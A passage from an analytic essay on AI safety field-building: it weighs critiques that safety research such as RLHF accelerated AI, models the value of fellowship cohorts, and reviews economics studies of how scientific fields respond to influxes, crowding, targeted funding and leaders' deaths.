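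The projects and the people who worked on them are largely documented, but accounts of what people argued inside the companies often rely on Ngo's memory, what others told him, or two journalists' books. Ngo accused Amodei of having been unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with size, but withdrew the accusation after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months.

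Training programmes had little to do with any of this. MATS was only running its third programme when ChatGPT appeared in the winter of 2022–23. Christiano had been writing on the forum LessWrong since 2010, and people like him came to the subject mainly through ideas and acquaintances. Ngo's history is therefore weak evidence against fellowships, but stronger evidence against the assumption that people who enter AI because of its dangers will reduce those dangers. That assumption matters to every programme that counts its alumni at AI companies as successes.

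### Whether it would have happened anyway

Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies that in the InstructGPT results, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to those of a model about 135 times the size, with 175 billion parameters, that had learned from examples alone. But Beth Barnes pointed out that the small model had probably learned to please the particular raters who judged it. Ngo at first thought this hardly affected his argument, then accepted that it could greatly reduce the 135-fold figure. He also cites an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no such training and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". That suggests training with human feedback helped to make a chatbot fit for the public, but it doesn't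 show how long companies would have needed to find a substitute.

One commenter listed Google Brain, Facebook's AI researchers and NVIDIA among those who would have made progress even if no one had been worried about extinction. Another estimated that the safety community could have sped up AI by two to four years at most.

Ngo answers that in 2022 the rivals closest to releasing something like ChatGPT also employed people who said they cared about safety. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, so Anthropic's restraint changed who came first but did not prevent the race. Each team could truthfully say that another would have released a chatbot anyway, but if all of them had refused, the public might have waited much longer for one. The same puzzle arises when two fellowships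 are interchangeable.

People disagreed about the safety case for WebGPT at the time. A commenter who was then on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling everyone involved that browsing was obviously a poor route to honest models.

### Whether the result was bad

Marks accepts many of Ngo's examples and says he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself. He defends human feedback as the right first step scientifically. If researchers had gone straight to debate between AI systems and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the debate had helped or whether the human ratings alone explained the result. He also thinks progress on alignment will inevitably make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. A gain in commercial value therefore doesn't prove the work was a mistake.

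Marks adds that things could be worse, because current models mostly don't do the damage they could, and they reason in ordinary language that people can monitor. He thinks both are partly due to the decision to build AI from language models. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than expected, but attributes most of it to luck. Neither is a neutral judge, since Marks works for one of the companies being criticised and Ngo wants researchers to move to the more theoretical work he now does.

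Another commenter thought companies would fix the obvious faults anyway, because they cannot sell a model that misbehaves too badly. On this view, safety researchers who fix those faults sooner mainly make the next model arrive earlier, which leaves less time for problems that companies have no commercial reason to solve. Even successful alignment work could then do net harm. The harm would be smaller if companies would have released the models with their faults unfixed, or if fixing today's faults teaches researchers something they need for later models.

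Some people defended the acceleration itself by appealing to an overhang, meaning a stock of unused chips or easy improvements that companies could later exploit all at once. They argued that using it up early would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo replies that safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit AI progress. Marks, who defends much of Christiano's reasoning, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

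One reply to Ngo restates the argument more carefully. What matters is how fast AI improves once it is nearly dangerous, and an earlier start slows that stage because fewer chips are available. If speeding AI up brings the stage forward by two years but makes it last twelve months instead of six, the field loses 24 months of early work and gains six months of late work. The trade is worthwhile only if a late month is worth more than four early ones, which is possible because researchers would then have nearly dangerous models to study. But another commenter expects AI to begin improving itself while spending on chips is rising fastest, which would make the timing of the speed-up about as bad as possible.

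Ngo's firmer claim is that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended should not be trusted with great power. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He softened part of his criticism when a reader showed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the companies, had praised an early paper on training with human feedback for measuring how the method breaks down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

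### One person against a cohort

In the first version of the invented fellowship, 30 trainees produced the equivalent of 8.25 years of a staff member's work, and the fellowship used the equivalent of 8. Suppose one trainee also founds an organisation that employs 20 researchers for four years. Half of the researchers would otherwise have done equally useful safety work elsewhere, and a year of a researcher's work is worth half a year of a staff member's. The organisation adds 80 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 years, more than twice what the whole cohort produced, and the multiplier rises from 1.0 to 3.5. If the founder would have started it a year later without the fellowship, only 5 of those years count and the multiplier is about 1.7.

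Suppose that instead of a founder, the cohort includes someone whose research makes AI take over safety work one week sooner. If the field has 1,100 people, it loses about 21 person-years of work, or 10.6 at the same half value. That is more than the cohort produced, so the multiplier becomes −0.3. A two-week speedup would cancel out the founder's contribution, even without counting any other harm from faster AI.

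A programme's average multiplier depends on how often its cohorts produce each kind of person. If one cohort in ten produces such a founder, the average is about 1.3. It falls to 0.7 if one cohort in ten also produces an advance that loses the field a month, but only to 1.2 if one in a hundred does.

The histories don't show these frequencies, because the people who told them chose them for how they turned out. Bergal was looking for people whose work she admired, and Ngo for safety work that had helped to build powerful AI. Someone who left MATS, founded an organisation and closed it a year later would appear in neither account. Decisions to hold work back are even less likely to be recorded. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies complex systems, says that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable. It published nothing about them and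 got almost no credit for holding back, and for some years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

MATS's own figures don't show how often its alumni have large effects, good or bad. About a tenth have co-founded organisations and perhaps another tenth work on capabilities, but most founders do not build an organisation like Apollo, and most people who work on capabilities do not measurably speed up AI. Even with complete records, it would take many cohorts to find out. The chance of seeing no seriously harmful advance in ten cohorts is 35 per cent if one cohort in ten produces one, and 90 per cent if one in a hundred does, so a programme with ten clean cohorts could have either rate.

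## What happened when other sciences grew

AI safety is too young for anyone to have followed its researchers through whole careers, and people in the field disagree about which results count as progress. Older sciences have decades of publication records, and a few suddenly gained or lost people for reasons unrelated to their research. Economists and sociologists have used these records to study whether adding researchers adds useful work and whether growth pushes researchers towards safe problems. Their findings don't provide a method for growing a field, and *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* concludes that the best ways to grow a new one "remain unclear".

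### Soviet mathematicians in America

For decades Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from Western ones. The authorities opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

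Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used this influx to measure what newcomers do to the people already in a field. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competitors in mind. For each of 29,392 American mathematicians, Borjas and Doran measured how closely the mix of fields in their earlier papers matched the Soviet mix. They then compared output before and after 1992:

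papers in a year = usual output + effect of that year + effect of experience + θ × overlap × after 1992

Here "after 1992" is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before. The coefficient θ is the change in yearly output for someone whose fields matched the Soviet mix exactly, compared with someone whose fields were unrelated to it. The estimate was −0.133, or about 2.2 fewer papers over the 17 years to 2008, which is a third of the 6.8 that the average American published.

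Few people overlapped completely, so the typical loss was much smaller. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average overlap was 0.09, which implies a loss of 0.2 papers, or 3 per cent. The loss was concentrated among the quarter who overlapped most. After 1992 they wrote about a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth for their year.

Mathematics as a whole gained only if the émigrés' papers outweighed these losses. Borjas and Doran estimated how much the Americans would have published without the influx, over a short and a long period. The table shows papers per year.

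| | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for the Americans without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by the Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by the émigrés in America | 371 | 433 |
| Total compared with the prediction | −236 | +284 |

Dividing the last row by the émigrés' papers gives a rough measure of displacement. Each émigré paper was associated with a fall of 0.6 papers in the American total over the first eight years, and a rise of 0.7 over the whole period. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés roughly filled a gap and did not greatly enlarge American mathematics. But the margins of error are wide. The figures for the first eight years are hard to reconcile with each émigré paper adding a full paper to the total. The figures for the whole period are compatible with that, and also with no addition.

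The newcomers did bring useful knowledge. Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked one of them for help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Americans in the overlapping fields who wrote papers with an émigré kept producing highly cited work at their old rate, although people who found such co-authors may already have been unusual. Doctoral students with an émigré supervisor later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3 per cent of students had an émigré supervisor, and students of Americans in the overlapping fields published less than before. Borjas and Doran estimate that the net effect on students was slightly negative.

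### Why fixed numbers of posts matter

American universities had almost no new posts to offer the émigrés. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, mathematics departments that award PhDs went from 6,008 to 6,147 full-time faculty with doctorates, a rise of 2.3 per cent. The number fell in the strongest 82 departments. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused.

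When the number of posts is fixed, each person appointed keeps someone else out, and mathematics gains only the difference between the two people's work. The share not displaced in the multiplier formula is then close to zero. This explains how the émigrés could do visible harm even though they increased the number of mathematicians in America by only about 1 per cent.

Mathematicians with less than ten years' experience suffered most. Complete overlap with the Soviet fields tripled the rate at which they stopped publishing, compared with no overlap. The effect was much weaker among more experienced mathematicians. Some displaced mathematicians moved to lower-ranked universities, and others left research for jobs such as quantitative trading on Wall Street. In AI safety, a displaced researcher could end up making AI systems more powerful, which would do more damage than displacement did in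 mathematics.

Borjas and Doran also compared the ten countries with the most mathematicians. The losses were larger where more émigrés had settled, and tended to be larger where mathematicians competed more for space in international journals. Ten countries are too few to separate the two causes well, but the pattern suggests that newcomers can crowd people out by competing for readers' attention, even where they take no jobs.

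AI safety is much less constrained by the number of jobs than American mathematics was in 1992. It has been growing quickly, partly through new organisations, so a recruit need not take a job that already existed. Junior research may be an exception, since employers say they lack the senior people to supervise more beginners. If so, a programme that trains junior researchers is adding people to the part of AI safety where they are most likely to compete for a limited number of jobs, as mathematicians did.

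Recruits to AI safety also differ from the émigrés, who were established mathematicians and went on to publish four times as many papers as the average American mathematician. Someone leaving a fellowship is unlikely to take a senior researcher's job, but will compete with other beginners, the group that lost most in mathematics. A less able recruit who displaces someone also adds less than an émigré with an exceptional record did.

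Papers are a better measure of progress in mathematics than in AI safety, because a correct proof stays correct. Even in mathematics, though, Borjas and Doran point out that a minor proof nobody wrote might have become the basis for an important one. In AI safety, doubling the number of papers would not persuade a critic like Wentworth that recruitment had worked.

### Leaving a crowded field

Some of the Americans responded to the influx by changing fields. To study these moves, Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, divided American mathematicians by whether their first paper, usually on the subject of their doctorate, was in one of the ten most popular Soviet fields. Those fields made up 53 per cent of Soviet papers and 37 per cent of American ones.

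In the 1980s, mathematicians who had started in one of the ten Soviet-style fields wrote 30 to 35 per cent of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005 the share had risen to about 50 per cent. Mathematicians who had started elsewhere moved into Soviet-style fields no more often than before. The influx made those who had started in Soviet-style fields about 12 percentage points more likely to write outside them, after adjusting for experience and other differences.

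New mathematicians avoided the crowded fields too. The share of Americans' first papers that were in the ten fields fell from 33 per cent in 1989 to about 22 per cent in 2007. Some of that decline reflected worldwide changes in taste, but the American share fell by 5.5 percentage points more than the share in other countries, which received a smaller influx for their size.

In mathematics, the arrival of strong competitors pushed people out of the busiest areas and into others, almost the opposite of the drift that critics of field-building expect. If AI safety worked the same way, an influx of recruits into interpretability might push experienced researchers towards neglected problems.

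Borjas and Doran did not measure how hard or important the fields were, so their results can't show whether mathematicians moved to less risky problems. They could also expect to publish in the fields they moved to. In AI safety, if funders select for visible results, crowding may only push researchers from one easy problem to the next.

Changing fields was slow even in mathematics. Before 1992, mathematicians who left the Soviet-style fields for the first time took an average of 2.3 years to publish their next paper, compared with about nine months for those who stayed in such a field. After 1992, those who left took an average of 5.1 years. Borjas and Doran could not tell whether changing fields caused the delay or whether people who were already struggling to publish were the ones who moved. Either way, a six-month fellowship or grant would have ended long before most of these people published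 in their new field.

### Whether growth makes researchers cautious

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied risk in biomedical chemistry more directly in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, using about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. They treated two chemicals as linked when both appeared in the same article. A link was a repeat if someone had already published it, new if it joined two known chemicals for the first time, and a jump if it involved a chemical that had never appeared before.

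Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of links were repeats, 12.4 per cent were new and 1.8 per cent were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of chemicals in the database grew about tenfold between 1980 and 2008. Novel work therefore grew roughly in step with the rest. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that growth makes scientists cautious.

Foster and his colleagues take a less favourable view, describing a growing focus on established knowledge. In 1983 there were 22 possible but untried links for every known one, and by 2008 there were 188, so researchers were using a shrinking fraction of their opportunities. But the number of possible pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of chemicals. Ten times as many chemicals give about a hundred times as many pairs, and researchers have no reason to test most of them. They would have had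 to become far more adventurous just to keep trying the same fraction of pairs. The stable shares seem to me a better guide to how cautious people were than that fraction.

Risky work did earn more citations when it succeeded. Articles containing only repeats received an average of 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. For a scientist who cares only about citations, a risky project is worthwhile if:

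chance of success with the risky project ÷ chance of success with the safe one > citations for the safe one ÷ citations for the risky one

The right-hand side is 8.38 / 11.00 = 0.76 for a new link and 8.38 / 12.90 = 0.65 for a new chemical. Foster and his colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, but they could not check because failed projects don't produce articles. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had taken more of these risks than other scientists. Foster and his colleagues therefore suggest that scientists occasionally take these risks in the hope of exceptional recognition.

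Successful risky work in biomedical chemistry earned only 1.3 to 1.5 times as many citations as less risky work, far short of the sevenfold reward that the hypothetical recruits in Wentworth's argument would need to justify choosing the hard problem. AI safety has no equivalent of the Nobel Prize to make up the difference. However, a new link between chemicals isn't necessarily more important than a repeated one, so these figures measure novelty and are weak evidence of whether scientists chose important problems.

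### Whether large fields stop noticing new ideas

Researchers in a growing field could keep trying new things but find it harder to get their work noticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced many papers with years when it produced few. Their measures included how unequally citations were distributed among papers and how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers stayed the same from one year to the next.

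When researchers in a field published more papers, its most-cited work became harder to displace. New papers were less likely to become highly cited or to disrupt existing work, and those that did become highly cited rarely did so by gradually attracting attention. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too many papers to consider rely on the ones everybody already knows.

This is compatible with the stable shares in biomedical chemistry, because the chemistry study measured what scientists published and this one measured what they cited. A field could produce the same proportion of novel work as it grew while a smaller proportion of it had any influence. James Evans worked on both studies, so they aren't wholly independent.

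Fields usually get older as they get larger, which weakens the citation study's evidence that size causes stagnation. A small new field may explore several approaches, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that they cannot rule this out. If size causes the stagnation, every additional recruit to AI safety makes it slightly harder for a new idea to get attention, but if fields settle on an approach as they age, slowing recruitment would not help keep AI safety open to new ideas.

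AI safety is tiny compared with the subjects in the citation study, which averaged more than 370,000 papers each over the whole period. The 2025 edition of the *Shallow review* listed about 770 outputs in a year. A small field can still settle early on a stable list of famous papers if newcomers take the same courses and learn from the same mentors. Since AI safety researchers disagree about what counts as progress, such a list could mean that they have found the right approach or that they have all made the same mistake.

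### What it costs to change someone's topic

If recruits drift away from the work that is most needed, a funder might pay them to do it. Governments already do this. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) explains that scientists know most about which ideas are promising, but competition to be first and gain prestige may lead them to prefer work other than what society needs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) therefore funds many projects that scientists propose themselves and also invites applications on topics it has chosen.

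*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. The estimate is based on how similar each invitation's topic was to a scientist's earlier work and how much money was on offer. Both affected whether scientists applied, but similarity mattered much more, according to the American Economic Association's summary. Even a small change of topic required substantial funding.

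In a draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change research direction slightly would take four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. He left that figure out of the published abstract, so it is best treated as rough. The extra $1 million is twice what the Center for AI Safety assumed it would cost to employ a talented scientist for a year. If redirecting an AI safety researcher cost nearly as much, a funder would do better to hire someone new for the neglected problem.

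Changing topics is probably easier in AI safety, where many researchers are young and few have spent decades building a laboratory. MATS changed its mix of topics within a year by choosing different mentors, although its participants had not yet settled on a topic. New American mathematicians also avoided crowded fields. Both cases suggest that funders should try to influence researchers' choice of topic at the start of their careers.

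Targeted funding is not necessarily wasteful, even for established scientists. Myers also found that the NIH's invitations appeared to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. An AI safety funder would find it harder to check this without an agreed measure of productivity.

### When a leading scientist dies

Established researchers may also influence which problems newcomers can work on. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how areas of the life sciences changed after an eminent scientist died prematurely. Such a death usually has nothing to do with how promising the area is, so a change in who publishes there afterwards probably results from losing the leader.

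The 2015 working paper covered 452 such scientists. After one died, that scientist's collaborators published much less in the area, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more. The additional articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited and to come from people new to the area. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that intellectual, social and resource barriers had kept outsiders away, and that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

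This raises a concern about AI safety fellowships, because fellows start as collaborators of established mentors, whereas the extra work in the life sciences came from people outside the leaders' circles. Wentworth's proposal to recruit physicists into a mostly separate community would bring in more such outsiders.

The evidence for that proposal is indirect, however. The study shows what happened when a leader disappeared, and a funder who brings in outsiders while the leaders are still active may get a different result. Losing a leader also does harm, since the collaborators' work fell. Borjas and Doran cite Fabian Waldinger's research on scientists who left Germany in the Nazi era, which found that the doctoral students they left behind suffered but their colleagues did not become less productive. Losing a mentor may therefore hurt beginners most, and beginners are the largest group AI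 safety is recruiting.

AI safety's leaders may also have less power to exclude people. They disagree openly about fundamental questions, and an outsider can publish a proposal on a public forum without persuading a journal editor. Funding could be the more serious barrier, because so much of it comes from a few funders who know the same people. A funder could test this by reserving some grants for applicants with no recommendation from an established AI safety researcher, then asking reviewers to compare their work with that of ordinary grantees without knowing how each person was chosen.
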